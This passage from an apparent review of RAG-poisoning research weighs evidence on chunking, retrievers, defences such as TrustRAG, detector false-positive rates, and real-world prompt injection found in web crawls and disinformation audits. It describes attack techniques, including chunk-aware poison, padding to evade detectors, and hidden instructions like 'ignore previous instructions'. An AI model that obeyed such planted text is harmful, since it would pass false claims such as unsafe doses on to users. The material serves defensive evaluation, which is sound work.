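*Confundo* provides some evidence of how chunking affects attacks when there is no reranker. In its threat model, the attacker embeds a short poisoned text in an otherwise ordinary document. The tested system split documents into chunks of 128 tokens and gave the model the top three. Earlier attacks had high success rates on documents too short to need splitting, but much lower rates on longer ones. On questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama 3 8B as the model, the best of four earlier attacks, AuthChain, had a success rate of 54%. The researchers' own attack, which they had trained to account for splitting, reached 88%.

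A comparison in the paper indicates that chunking reduces the new attack's success mainly after retrieval. Without its preparation for real pipelines, the attack reached the context for 91% of questions instead of 100%, and its success rate with Llama 3 8B fell from 88% to 59%. If the model had been just as easy to mislead when it saw the poison, the success rate would have fallen only to about 80%. The further drop may have occurred because a fragment can match the question without containing the whole false claim.

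This calculation assumes that the attack can succeed only on exposed questions, which isn't quite true here. Another weakened version of the attack got its text into the context for 5% of questions but succeeded on 9% with Qwen3 8B, so on at least 4% of questions the system gave the attacker's answer without the attacker's text in its context.

Chunk length had almost no effect in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, which compared chunks of 512 and 768 tokens, with overlaps of 64 and 100 tokens. This is compatible with the other studies because their chunks were much shorter. A chunk of 512 tokens holds nearly 400 words of English, and each poisoned text was a single paragraph, so most cuts would have left it whole. A chunk of 128 characters holds about 20 words. The effect probably depends on the length of the chunk relative to the poisoned text, so a test that compares only two large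 chunk lengths can easily miss it.

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* tries to measure the damage from cutting. For a query q and a poisoned document D, it divides the similarity of the best chunk by the similarity of the whole document:

$$\text{signal retention} = \frac{\max_{c \in D}\; \mathrm{Sim}(q,c)}{\mathrm{Sim}(q,D)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the best chunk matches the query as well as the whole document did. For PoisonedRAG, the median over 100 documents was about 0.71 with 512-character chunks and 0.32 with 128-character chunks. The adapted attack had medians of 0.95 and 0.81 for the same two sizes. According to the paper, rerankers reliably pass a chunk along only if its value is at least 0.70.

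The figure of 0.32 is hard to reconcile with how PoisonedRAG works. Chen and colleagues describe the black-box version, the one tested here, as putting the exact target question at the start of the planted text. The first 128 characters would then contain most or all of the question, and should match it at least as well as the whole document does. Splitting the text might separate the question from the false answer, which would lower the success rate but not the similarity. Until someone repeats the measurement, it is safer to conclude that small chunks can weaken older attacks than to rely on the size of the effect.

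In the pharmacy case, the engineers should add the full wiki page to the test corpus, with the false dose in its natural place, and process it with the same software that prepares the real documents. If they insert the false sentence as a ready-made chunk, they skip the chunking step, which may determine whether the attack works. They should also repeat the test with the sentence in several places on the page, since one badly placed chunk boundary can make the system look safer than it is.

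### Retriever, dataset and model in combination

Most of the experiments so far changed one part of the system at a time, but Pereira and colleagues tested every combination of their settings, 108 in all. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* did the same with two chunk lengths and two overlaps added, which made 432 configurations. Its questions came from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, and its system had no reranker.

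The retriever, the dataset and the context size had the largest effects on exposure. Replacing BM25 with a graph-based retriever, which follows links between related documents, lowered exposure by 17.0 percentage points. Using MS-MARCO rather than HotpotQA lowered it by 10.3 points, and increasing the context from two passages to five raised it by 9.2 points. However, the choice of model had the largest effect on the attack success rate, and context size was not among the five largest effects.

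Every response in this study was the attacker's answer, the correct answer, or a refusal, so the three percentage-point changes in each row below should add up to zero, apart from rounding.

| Change | Attacker's answer | Correct answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 to dense retriever | −7.3 | +9.8 | −2.5 |
| BM25 to graph-based retriever | −14.3 | +6.5 | +7.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout to gpt-oss-120b | +16.9 | −8.8 | −8.0 |

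The graph-based retriever has the best result in the first column, but more than half of its improvement comes from questions that the system no longer answered. The dense retriever prevented fewer attacks but gave users more correct answers. A pharmacy that prefers no answer to the risk of a wrong dose might reasonably choose the graph-based retriever, while a shop where wrong answers do little harm might not.

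The dense retriever also lowered attack success by 7.3 points but exposure by only 4.0. Even if every prevented exposure had prevented a successful attack, at least 3.3 points of the drop must come from a lower success rate given exposure, probably because the dense retriever also found better unpoisoned passages to place beside the poisoned ones.

Results varied a good deal around these averages. The strongest interaction was between dataset and retriever, so the benefit of changing the retriever depended on the collection. The graph-based retriever had its largest advantage on MS-MARCO, while exposure on HotpotQA stayed high whichever retriever the researchers used. The average effect of a retriever in this study is therefore a weak guide to its effect on a collection of medicine leaflets.

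The finding that BM25 was the most vulnerable retriever also conflicts with *RAGuard*. In its tests on Natural Questions without a defence, the attack success rate with BM25 was zero when poison made up 5 to 20% of the corpus and 1.1% when it made up 30%. With the ordinary dense retriever, the rate was 10.1% when poison made up 10% of the corpus.

The likely explanation is how the poisoned texts were written. In the 432-configuration study, each one opened with a sentence containing the question and the false claim, then repeated the question's key terms. BM25 scores passages on that kind of overlap. In *RAGuard*, a language model rewrote the passage that held the right answer, adding a false statement, reversing a fact or corrupting a step of reasoning. The rewritten passage has no more of the question's words than the original, so BM25 gives it no advantage.

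Still, a rewrite that keeps the same keywords should score about as well as the original, and both should fit among the five passages in the context, so a rate of exactly zero is somewhat surprising. *RAGuard* concludes that its poison works through how dense retrievers represent meaning, but acknowledges that results from simple rewrites may underestimate stronger attacks.

In their shopping-assistant study, Yin and colleagues found that, on the 55 queries both retrievers shared, the choice of retriever made a negligible difference for every attack except CORE-reason, which worked better with the dense retriever. Together, the three studies give the pharmacy no reason to think that either kind of retriever is generally safer against poisoned documents. An attacker who knows or guesses which kind a system uses can tailor poisoned documents to it.

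### When the attacker does not know the question

Most attacks in these experiments target a question whose wording the attacker knows in advance. Chen and colleagues list the assumptions behind 12 earlier attacks. Six require the attacker to know the exact question, and five more require the attacker to know the topic or have a sample of questions. A whole-pipeline test that uses the wording the attacker targeted therefore leaves out one of the main uncertainties of real use, which is how users will word their questions.

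*Confundo* tested the effect of wording by rephrasing the questions after writing the poison. The paper's own attack lost 7% of its success, while the earlier attacks, already weakened by chunking, lost a further 40 to 50%. The earlier attacks' loss is much larger than the retrieval results of Zhang and colleagues would suggest, since rephrasing lowered PoisonedRAG's retrieval by only 8 percentage points there. Perhaps a fragment that barely matches the original question drops out more easily when the wording changes, or perhaps the reworded question also changes how the model uses the passage. *Confundo*'s comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't separate exposure from success given exposure.

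In Chen and colleagues' study, the attacker knows neither the system nor its users' questions. To guess the questions, the attacker uses a language model to simulate several kinds of user, from novice to expert, and generate questions each might ask about a fact. The attacker then writes a single document to suit those questions. The researchers test the document on the datasets' own questions, which were not used to write it.

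The attack therefore achieved its 76.5% success rate, with one fact per document, without the attacker seeing the test questions. It succeeded much less often when one document had to cover many facts.

Uncertainty about how users will word their questions therefore protects a system mainly against attackers who haven't planned for it, as do chunking and reranking. It may not protect the pharmacy much even against those attackers, because there are a limited number of ways to ask how much paracetamol is safe, and someone editing a wiki page on the subject needs to change only one fact.

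## Matched comparisons and the testing of defences

Suppose somebody edits a wiki that a pharmacy's AI assistant retrieves from, and the next day the assistant wrongly tells a customer that 8 grams of paracetamol is safe. The edit is a likely cause, but the model might have given the same answer without it, because an attacker looking for a plausible false answer may have chosen one that the model already tends to give. To find out, the engineers have to ask the same question again with the same model and settings, but without the edit.

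A defence affects every question, so it may prevent some wrong answers and cause others. Comparing the overall rates of wrong answers with and without the defence can't show how many it prevented and how many it caused.

### Four runs of each question

Dahal and Xiong ran each question four times, once for each combination of clean or poisoned retrieval and defence off or on. They used PoisonedRAG on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with five retrieved passages and Llama 3 8B as the main model. In the first round of scoring, an answer was "target-positive" if it contained the attacker's answer as a string.

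Comparing the two undefended runs question by question shows the effect of the attack. On HotpotQA, 60 of the 100 answers were target-positive with one poisoned passage planted per question, compared with 17 with clean retrieval. The poison turned 46 answers from negative to positive, while 14 were positive in both runs. Counting positives in the poisoned run alone would attribute 60 successes to the attack instead of 46. On Natural Questions, only 2 answers were positive with clean retrieval, and 62 of the 64 positives in the poisoned run were new. HotpotQA's higher baseline may come from questions that ask which of two named things fits a description, since an ordinary answer can mention both.

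Dahal and Xiong also reran the poisoned questions after deleting the poisoned passages from the context, without retrieving replacements. This eliminated 45 of the 46 new positives, and 74 of 79 when each question had five poisoned passages. Those five passages had filled every context, so after the deletion the model had to answer from memory. For the five questions that remained positive, its answer from memory still contained the target, although its answer with clean retrieval had not. The poison seems to have done part of its damage there by displacing genuine passages that would have corrected the model. Clean retrieval restores those passages, so it is the better baseline for deciding what an attack caused.

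### Prevented and introduced answers

The two poisoned runs measure the effect of the defence. Let P be the share of all questions on which switching it on changes the answer from target-positive to target-negative (prevented), and J the share on which it does the opposite (introduced). The net reduction is

$$N = P - J = r_{p0} - r_{p1},$$

where $r_{p0}$ and $r_{p1}$ are the target-positive rates under poisoning without and with the defence. The clean runs give a further quantity, $H = r_{c1} - r_{c0}$, the rise in target-positive answers that the defence causes when there is no poison.

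Dahal and Xiong tested three defences that change how the system answers. TrustRAG filters suspicious passages, then has the model resolve conflicts between the rest and its own knowledge. KeywordAgg is an adaptation of RobustRAG, the certified defence described earlier. The third is simply an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. These are the string-match results on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, out of 100 questions:

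| Defence | Clean, off → on | Poisoned, off → on | Prevented | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeywordAgg | 17 → 7 | 60 → 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Cautious prompt | 17 → 4 | 60 → 72 | 7 | 19 |
| TrustRAG | 17 → 29 | 60 → 60 | 20 | 20 |

TrustRAG stopped a third of the attacks but introduced as many target-positive answers as it prevented, so the total didn't change. An evaluation that counted only prevented answers would miss this. With five poisoned passages, TrustRAG prevented 65 target-positive answers and introduced only one.

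Random variation would also produce equal numbers of prevented and introduced answers. If a model's answers vary from run to run, repeating the undefended run shows how many labels change by chance. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for TrustRAG's net reduction of zero runs from −12 to 13 percentage points.

A deployer has to weight N and H by how often each situation occurs. If a share π of the relevant questions meets a poisoned corpus, the defence lowers the rate of target-positive answers by

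$$\pi N - (1-\pi) H.$$

On Natural Questions with one poisoned passage, TrustRAG had N = 18 and H = 9 percentage points, so the expression is positive only if π is above one third. At a prevalence of 1%, TrustRAG would raise the rate by nearly 9 points, even though it works under attack. But these figures come from string matching, which understates TrustRAG's performance.

### Mentioning an answer and endorsing it

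TrustRAG tends to give long answers, with a median of about 170 words on clean questions, and a long answer can mention the false claim to reject it. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of HotpotQA answers in which TrustRAG had changed the string label. They confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the defended answer mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting the poisoned evidence. The net reduction on these 40 pairs was therefore 10, compared with zero by string matching.

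GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer endorsed the target. The table shows how many answers out of 100 were judged to do so when there was one poisoned passage, with uncertain cases in brackets.

| Defence | HotpotQA: string | HotpotQA: endorsed | Natural Questions: string | Natural Questions: endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 (9) | 64 | 42 (11) |
| KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 (13) | 42 | 20 (13) |
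| Cautious prompt | 72 | 61 (10) | 70 | 55 (13) |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 (10) | 46 | 7 (11) |

On Natural Questions, the choice of scoring rule reverses the order of KeywordAgg and TrustRAG. On HotpotQA, it changes TrustRAG from no help to clearly the best defence. Even if all of TrustRAG's uncertain cases were endorsements and none of the undefended system's were, TrustRAG would still reduce the number of endorsements from 35 to 21. The cautious prompt made results worse under both rules.

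In a blinded check of 100 answers, which deliberately included many difficult ones, the judge gave a definite verdict on endorsement for 69 and agreed with the human label on 64 of those. It was uncertain about another 26. The researchers assigned the human labels themselves.

String-matching results also depend on how much of the answer the software saves. An early version of the researchers' code saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's final response, and string matching found 23 target-positive answers on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage and 26 with five. With the full responses, the counts were 60 and 91.

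Changing the scoring rule changes conditional risk and end-to-end risk by the same proportion, because it affects the number of successes but not exposure. Suppose the pharmacy had used string matching, and switching to a judge reduced its successes by the same proportion as the undefended HotpotQA count, which fell from 60 to 35. The conditional risk would fall from 75% to about 44%, the end-to-end risk from exposed questions from 30% to about 18%, and the forecast of poisoned answers from 30 a year to 17 or 18. The clean baseline has to use the same rule. Otherwise, the engineers would be subtracting a count of answers that mention the poisoned claim from a count of answers that endorse it.

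### Lower exposure or lower conditional risk

Some defences, such as filters and provenance rules (which admit only documents from approved sources), keep poisoned text out of the context. Others, such as prompts and voting schemes, make the model less likely to follow poisoned text that reaches the context. TrustRAG does both.

A retrieval test can measure the first effect if the engineers count the poisoned passages left after the filter. A fixed-context test measures the second, but it shows what a filter does only if the experimenter inserts the poison before the filter runs. An end-to-end test can show both if the engineers record each context.

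*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto et al., 2026) tested a filter with three layers. The first groups similar passages and keeps the largest group, the second looks for passages that open with the user's question, and the third uses a language model to check whether each passage contradicts the model's prior knowledge. The attacker planted five passages per question and paraphrased the question to get past the second layer. With only the first two layers running, the attack succeeded on 32% of 100 Natural Questions queries under live retrieval. When the researchers placed the planted passages at the top of the context, it succeeded on 57% of 30 queries. Missed retrieval probably doesn't explain the gap, since the live retriever returned an average of 4.97 of the five planted passages. The passages' position in the context and the small size of the second sample may both contribute.

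Adding the third layer under live retrieval cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 32% to 15% and raised the rate of correct answers from 43% to 61%. On HotpotQA, the average number of planted passages left in the context fell from 2.55 to 1.22. This average doesn't determine how many contexts were still poisoned, because nearly every context may have kept one planted passage, or about a quarter may have kept all five and the rest none.

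One poisoned passage is often enough to produce the target answer. When Dahal and Xiong planted five passages per HotpotQA question, 96 answers were target-positive. In all 96 cases, at least one of the planted passages could produce the target answer on its own. A filter that removes four of the five poisoned passages may therefore leave much of the risk in place.

Filtering can also raise the conditional risk even when the model stays the same. Suppose a filter at the pharmacy reduces exposure from 40 questions in 100 to 10, and the poison that gets through succeeds on 9 of those 10. Conditional risk rises from 75% to 90% because the filter removed a larger share of the less convincing poison, but end-to-end risk from exposed questions falls from 30% to 9%. An engineer who compared only conditional risks would reject a useful defence.

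Poison may also reach the model by a route that the filter doesn't check. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* tested a system that retrieves text chunks and descriptions from an automatically built graph of the documents. Its provenance filter withheld chunks from unregistered documents, but wording from those documents could still reach the model through the graph, so a count of poisoned chunks would have underestimated exposure.

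### Selected attacks and refused questions

Many evaluations of defences begin with attacks that worked on the undefended system. In the InceptionRAG study, Zhang and colleagues report a "bypass rate", the share of these attacks that still succeed with the defence on. This is a reasonable measure of how well an attack survives, but an incomplete measure of protection. It leaves out every question on which the undefended system resisted the attack, and those are the only questions on which the defence can introduce failures.

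With TrustRAG's string-match results on HotpotQA, the bypass rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67%. This excludes the 20 introduced answers, so a defence can have a bypass rate below 100% even if the total number of successes stays the same or rises.

Refusals distort the count in a different way. If an attack succeeds on 22% of questions and a defence refuses 75% of questions at random, the attack success rate falls to 5.5%, although the defence has detected nothing. The rate among the questions the system still answers remains 22%.

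The construction study found a similar result. It tested a three-layer defence in all eight on-off combinations on 150 questions about UK building rules, with three runs of each. Without a defence, five poisoned passages per question succeeded on 22% of targets. One layer checked whether the cited evidence supported each answer and withheld the answer if it couldn't confirm this. Every combination with that layer met the study's standard for a low attack success rate, but only by refusing 69 to 80% of poisoned queries, and clean accuracy fell by up to 74 percentage points. In the main set of experiments, the checker never labelled an answer as contradicting its evidence, only as "cannot be confirmed".

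The provenance filter did not measurably reduce clean accuracy in the configuration used, although another configuration reduced it by 32 points. This filter, too, kept the attack success rate low without identifying false claims, because it excluded all unregistered documents, true or false. Excluding them may suit a pharmacy if someone registers new leaflets promptly.

Correct answers, attacker's answers and refusals therefore need separate counts. In an extreme example from *TRIS*, a version of RobustRAG had an attack success rate of 1% on HotpotQA but answered only 5% of the attacked questions correctly, so at least 94% of its answers contained neither the correct answer nor the attacker's. Bin Munir and colleagues used a simplified version of the defence and base no claim on the 5%, which they couldn't reproduce in a smaller run where 53% of answers were correct and 13% followed the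 attacker.

It remains unclear how much TrustRAG reduces accuracy in ordinary use. When Dahal and Xiong tested it on 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge could not classify 147 of the answers as correct or incorrect.

### Detectors when poison is rare

A detector that works well at one dose can fail at another. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that examine how the retrieval scores of the five passages differ and block the answer if the pattern looks unusual. Set to block about 1% of clean questions, the best two caught 59 of the 60 target-positive answers on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage. With five, they caught none of 96, because the context had no genuine passages for the poisoned ones to stand out from.

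Even a detector that catches all the poison can be impractical if poison is rare. Yin and colleagues trained Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, on attacked and clean product descriptions from 104 queries. On other queries, with one attacked document for each clean one, its false discovery rate (the share of alarms that were false) was about 3%. With roughly nine clean documents per attacked one, as in the lists that the shopping assistant retrieves, the rate averaged 29%. The test used the same seven attacks as the training, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would detect new ones.

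Yin and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger share of clean documents. That explains most of it. Let ρ be the share of documents that are poisoned, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-positive rate, the share of clean documents that it flags. Then

$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{\rho d}{\rho d + (1-\rho) f}.$$

With f = 3% and d = 100%, the results are as follows:

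| Documents poisoned | False alarms per true alarm | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.27 | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 0.3% |

If one in ten retrieved documents were attacked, 21% of alarms would be false, less than the observed 29%. The guard may have flagged clean documents somewhat more often in the retrieved lists, or fewer than one in ten documents in those lists may have been attacked.

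If one document in 10,000 were poisoned, somebody reviewing the alarms would read about 300 harmless documents for each poisoned one. For half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean documents, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n, so engineers would need to test it on 30,000 clean documents without a false alarm to show that its rate is this low.

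The poisoned share also depends on where the detector runs. The pharmacy's system retrieves five passages for each of its 500,000 questions a year, or 2.5 million passages. On the earlier assumptions, poison reaches the context about 40 times a year. A filter with a 3% false-positive rate would remove about 75,000 genuine passages to catch those 40. If its errors are independent, 14% of questions, or about 70,000 a year, would lose at least one genuine passage. If one in 2,000 of those questions got a wrong answer as a result, the filter would cause about 35 wrong answers a year and prevent 30.

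Losing genuine passages can also make the remaining poisoned passages more effective. In Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA test with one poisoned passage, the attack succeeded, as measured by string match, on 10 of 21 questions (48%) when the context held all the evidence needed for the correct answer, 31 of 57 (54%) when it held some, and 19 of 22 (86%) when it held none.

### Ranking documents and choosing a threshold

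Published evaluations often omit the false-positive rate required for these calculations. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 evaluations of defences and found that 12 didn't report it for the threshold the defence used. The rate can be high; in their own tests, the first stage of TrustRAG removed 1.4% of clean candidates from a medical corpus but 66.5% from a financial one.

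A common measure of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen poisoned document a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC measures how well the detector ranks documents. A working filter also needs a threshold score above which it removes documents, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

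Kumar and Sahaym tested their own detector on poisoned medical texts that they had padded with meaningless shuffled words to match the length of the clean ones, leaving the false claims intact. The detector still had an AUROC of 0.953, but at its working threshold its miss rate rose from 0% to 98.6%, and the share of planted poison that reached the context rose from 0% to 94%. Moving the threshold to allow 5% false positives would have cut the miss rate to 32.1%. With one poisoned document in 10,000, that setting would still produce about 740 false alarms for each poisoned document caught.

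In other cases the ranking failed too. At least 8 of the 21 evaluations used PoisonedRAG texts that included the target question. Kumar and Sahaym deleted that question and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the planted texts, but one published filter's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and its miss rate rose from 19% to 76%. (This filter is also called RAGuard but is not the *RAGuard* discussed earlier.) The filter's good results had depended largely on the presence of the target question, which an attacker can easily remove.

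The study is a small preprint that used 40 evaluation questions for each combination of corpus and attack, one small retriever and no reranker. The researchers don't recommend their own detector, because an attacker who adapted to it got 97.7% of poisoned documents through. But the padding in their experiment required no knowledge of the detector's scores, and somebody editing the pharmacy's wiki could just as easily pad a false page to the length of a genuine leaflet.

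## Evidence from systems in use

The forecast of 30 poisoned answers a year at the pharmacy depends on invented numbers for how often the wiki page is poisoned (1% of the time) and how many customers ask about adult doses of paracetamol (2%). Laboratory experiments can't provide either number, so the evidence has to come from real documents and real questions.

### Hidden instructions on the public web

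Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for instructions to AI systems in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Reviewers sorted the 27,860 matches, some in groups and some individually, and confirmed 12,075 as instructions meant for an AI system. The rest included tutorials and articles about prompt injection.

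The confirmed instructions were on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 8 in a million. They were on 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), or about 1 in 87,000.

The paper's abstract gives a larger total of 15,387 instructions, which includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. The researchers searched these for the same kinds of phrases, so there is no denominator for calculating a rate from the extra results. Those results raise the number of affected hosts from 285 to 2,042. Dividing 2,042 by the 24.8 million hosts in the Common Crawl sample would overstate the host rate about sevenfold.

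The page rate and the host rate can give very different estimates for a particular corpus, because affected pages cluster. In Common Crawl, an affected host had 34 affected pages on average. Suppose the pharmacy copied 10,000 pages from 20 websites chosen at random. Based on the page rate, the chance of copying at least one affected page would be about 8% if those pages were spread evenly over the web. Based on the host rate, it would be about 0.02%. The actual chance is probably between the two, since a large site has more pages on which an instruction could appear. Pharmacies also don't choose their sources at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains than among obscure ones, although job listings and shopping sites had raised rates even among popular domains.

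Website owners use most of these instructions against software that copies their pages, not against the people who will read the answers. Of the 15,387 instructions, 8,469 tell the model to produce rubbish, 4,093 are meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 are meant to expose automated visitors (an instruction can belong to several groups). Only 1,521, on 1,257 pages, are meant to promote a product, source or person. Even if all 1,257 pages had come from Common Crawl, they would make up only about one in a million of its pages. Another 13 instructions are meant to extract secrets.

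Users had added instructions to somebody else's site, for instance in comments, on 127 of the 1.2 billion pages. This is closer to the pharmacy's case, in which an outsider edits a wiki. But the search would have missed the pharmacy's poisoned page, because "The maximum daily dose is 8 grams" contains no telltale phrase and nothing in the text distinguishes an attack from an honest mistake. The rate of 8 in a million therefore covers only explicit instructions, not planted false claims, which are the subject of most of the laboratory work.

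Some of the instructions on a page would be left out of a corpus made from it. About 70% were in places that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the page's code or the server's headers. Software that keeps only the page's text would discard most of these, but it would keep text that the site hides in other ways, such as white text on a white background. Of the 4,608 instructions in ordinary page elements, at least 2,703 were invisible to a reader, so a moderator checking the pages by eye would have missed them.

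### How long the instructions stay

Prevalence also depends on how long poison stays in place. Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Where a copy existed, 93% of the pages already contained an instruction three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier.

These figures make the instructions look more durable than they typically are, because a snapshot is more likely to catch an instruction that stays up for two years than one that stays up for two days. About a third of the instructions present in ordinary page elements in October 2025 no longer appeared by January 2026, although some sites may have shown the researchers' browser a different page.

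A monthly archive will rarely capture a wiki edit that a moderator reverts within the hour. The pharmacy's system could still copy the page during that hour and keep the false dose until its next copy, which would be a week later if the system refreshes its corpus weekly. Counting web pages would not reveal this exposure.

### Whether models obey instructions found on the web

The researchers also gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the instructions they had found and asked them to summarize each page. This was a fixed-context test with text that strangers had written for their own purposes. When the pages were in plain text, the models followed the instructions in 3.9% of runs overall, and the small models did so in 8.0%. When the pages included their HTML code, the overall rate was 1.1%, partly because long inputs caused some models to fail before producing a usable answer.

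The pharmacy's software converts every page to plain text before cutting it into chunks, so plain text is the relevant format. The 3.9% rate is far below the 78% that planted commands reached in the CorruptRAG experiments when the prompt contained no warning. The instructions on the web are mostly crude, and few were written for a particular system.

However, 3.9% isn't quite the conditional risk for a typical affected page. The researchers sampled from a list of distinct instructions, so a wording that appeared once was as likely to be selected as one that appeared on thousands of pages, even though 54 templates account for 95% of all cases. Some of the 100 instructions may also have come from server headers. The plain-text version wouldn't have contained those, so the models could not have followed them, and the rate given exposure would be higher than 3.9%.

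### Counts from security companies

Google's threat intelligence staff scanned several editions of Common Crawl and described the results in *AI threats in the wild* (2026). They searched for typical phrases, had Gemini classify the matches and checked the results by hand. Most of the genuine attempts they describe were pranks, search-engine promotion or efforts to keep AI systems away, and the few attempts at theft were unsophisticated.

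Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. At that pace it would triple in a year. But Google published no counts, so the growth could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Editions of the archive also range from 2 to 3 billion pages, so some of the rise could come from a larger edition unless Google adjusted for size.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described 12 cases from its own monitoring in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026). It also described a scam advertisement with 24 hidden attempts to make an automated reviewer approve it. The team knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has worked against a deployed reviewer. Forcepoint published a similar collection, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*.

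Collections like these show what attackers try, but the proportions depend on where the company looks. In Unit 42's data, 14.2% of detections were attempts to destroy data. In the academic study, the closest category, which covers commands such as deleting a database, made up about 1%. Both percentages are shares of detections, so they don't measure how often systems are attacked.

Commercial motives may matter more than malicious ones. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that tried to make an AI assistant remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses, some of them in health and finance, and ready-made tools for doing this are freely available. The prompts were inside links, mostly behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI", and took effect when a user clicked. They therefore bypass retrieval, so the count doesn't help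 estimate the number of poisoned documents in a corpus. Microsoft also doesn't say how many links it examined or how many people clicked. For the pharmacy, the finding is mainly a reason to think about who might want to influence its answers, such as a maker of painkillers, which has a steadier motive than a vandal.

### Two audits of the same disinformation network

Auditors can test live products using poisoned documents that others have already planted, such as those on the Pravda network. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network's roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own.

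In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots. The audit used 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, The Decoder reported. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time, and seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly, according to Nukta's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn*.

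Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

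The contrast is often put as one between loaded questions and ordinary ones, but the second study didn't sample ordinary questions either. All 13 started from a known false claim. Five came from NewsGuard's report, five followed obscure details in Pravda stories, and three concerned broad claims that the press had widely debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. An appendix to the article, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists the citations for each question, which add up as follows:

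| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| From NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure details | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| Broad claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |

The choice of topics can't explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%. Even if all 21 supporting answers had been replies to the NewsGuard questions, the rate on those questions would have been 21 out of 160, or 13%. The selection of chatbots alone is also unlikely to explain the gap. NewsGuard tested the same four products and six others. If the four had repeated falsehoods 13% of the time in that audit too, the other six would have had to average about 46% for the overall rate to reach 33%.

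Differences in scoring and prompt wording could also explain the gap. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, that some prompts were designed to get past safety filters, and that the 33% includes answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. If the last criticism is right, the figure has the same fault as the string matching that Dahal and Xiong examined. Without the answers NewsGuard collected, outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributes to the gap.

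### What the audit rates estimate

In both audits, the false claim was already online and the auditors asked about it. The rates are therefore closest to an end-to-end risk for target queries, with prevalence fixed at 1. They are more realistic than rates from tests on a copy of Wikipedia with planted texts, because they come from live products with real search results, but they don't measure how often users ask such questions.

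The second study reports enough data to separate the stages. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, 4 supported the false claim and 30 debunked it, although 10 of those 30 presented the matter as "conflicting reports". If a citation counts as exposure, exposure was 8%, conditional risk was 12% (4 of 34), and risk through exposure was 1% of all answers. Of the 382 answers that did not cite Pravda, 17 (4.5%) supported a false claim, so most of the false answers had no visible connection to the network.

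Gemini accounts for much of this. It gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, which was 13.5% of its own answers, and never cited a Pravda site. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations. Either Gemini's errors had another cause, or it used sources that it didn't show. Citations may not list everything that was in the context, and the network's material also appears on the sites it copies from. An auditor could tell what Gemini used from the retrieved passages, but a system's operator can see those and an outside auditor usually can't.

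The 416 answers also provide less information than 416 independent answers would, because each chatbot answered each question eight times and in most cases either cited Pravda every time or never did. Copilot cited the network in all eight answers to three of the questions and in four of eight answers to another. Grok cited it in six of eight answers to one question. No other combination of chatbot and question produced a citation of the network. This fits the earlier observation that a retriever tends to return the same passages for the same wording. The sample that matters for exposure is the 13 questions, and a different 13 could easily have given 2% or 20% instead of 8%.

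Weighting by real traffic could change the result more than any of this. Suppose nine in ten people who ask about these subjects ask broad questions and the rest ask narrow ones. At the rates in the table, exposure would be 0.9 × 0 plus 0.1 × 10.6%, or about 1%. If everyone asked narrow questions, it would be 10.6%. Alyukov and colleagues argue that users are unlikely to meet this material under normal conditions. That is plausible, but they infer it from the type of question that produced citations. Checking it would require aggregate data on how people use chatbots, which they ask AI companies to release.

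### Gaps in coverage

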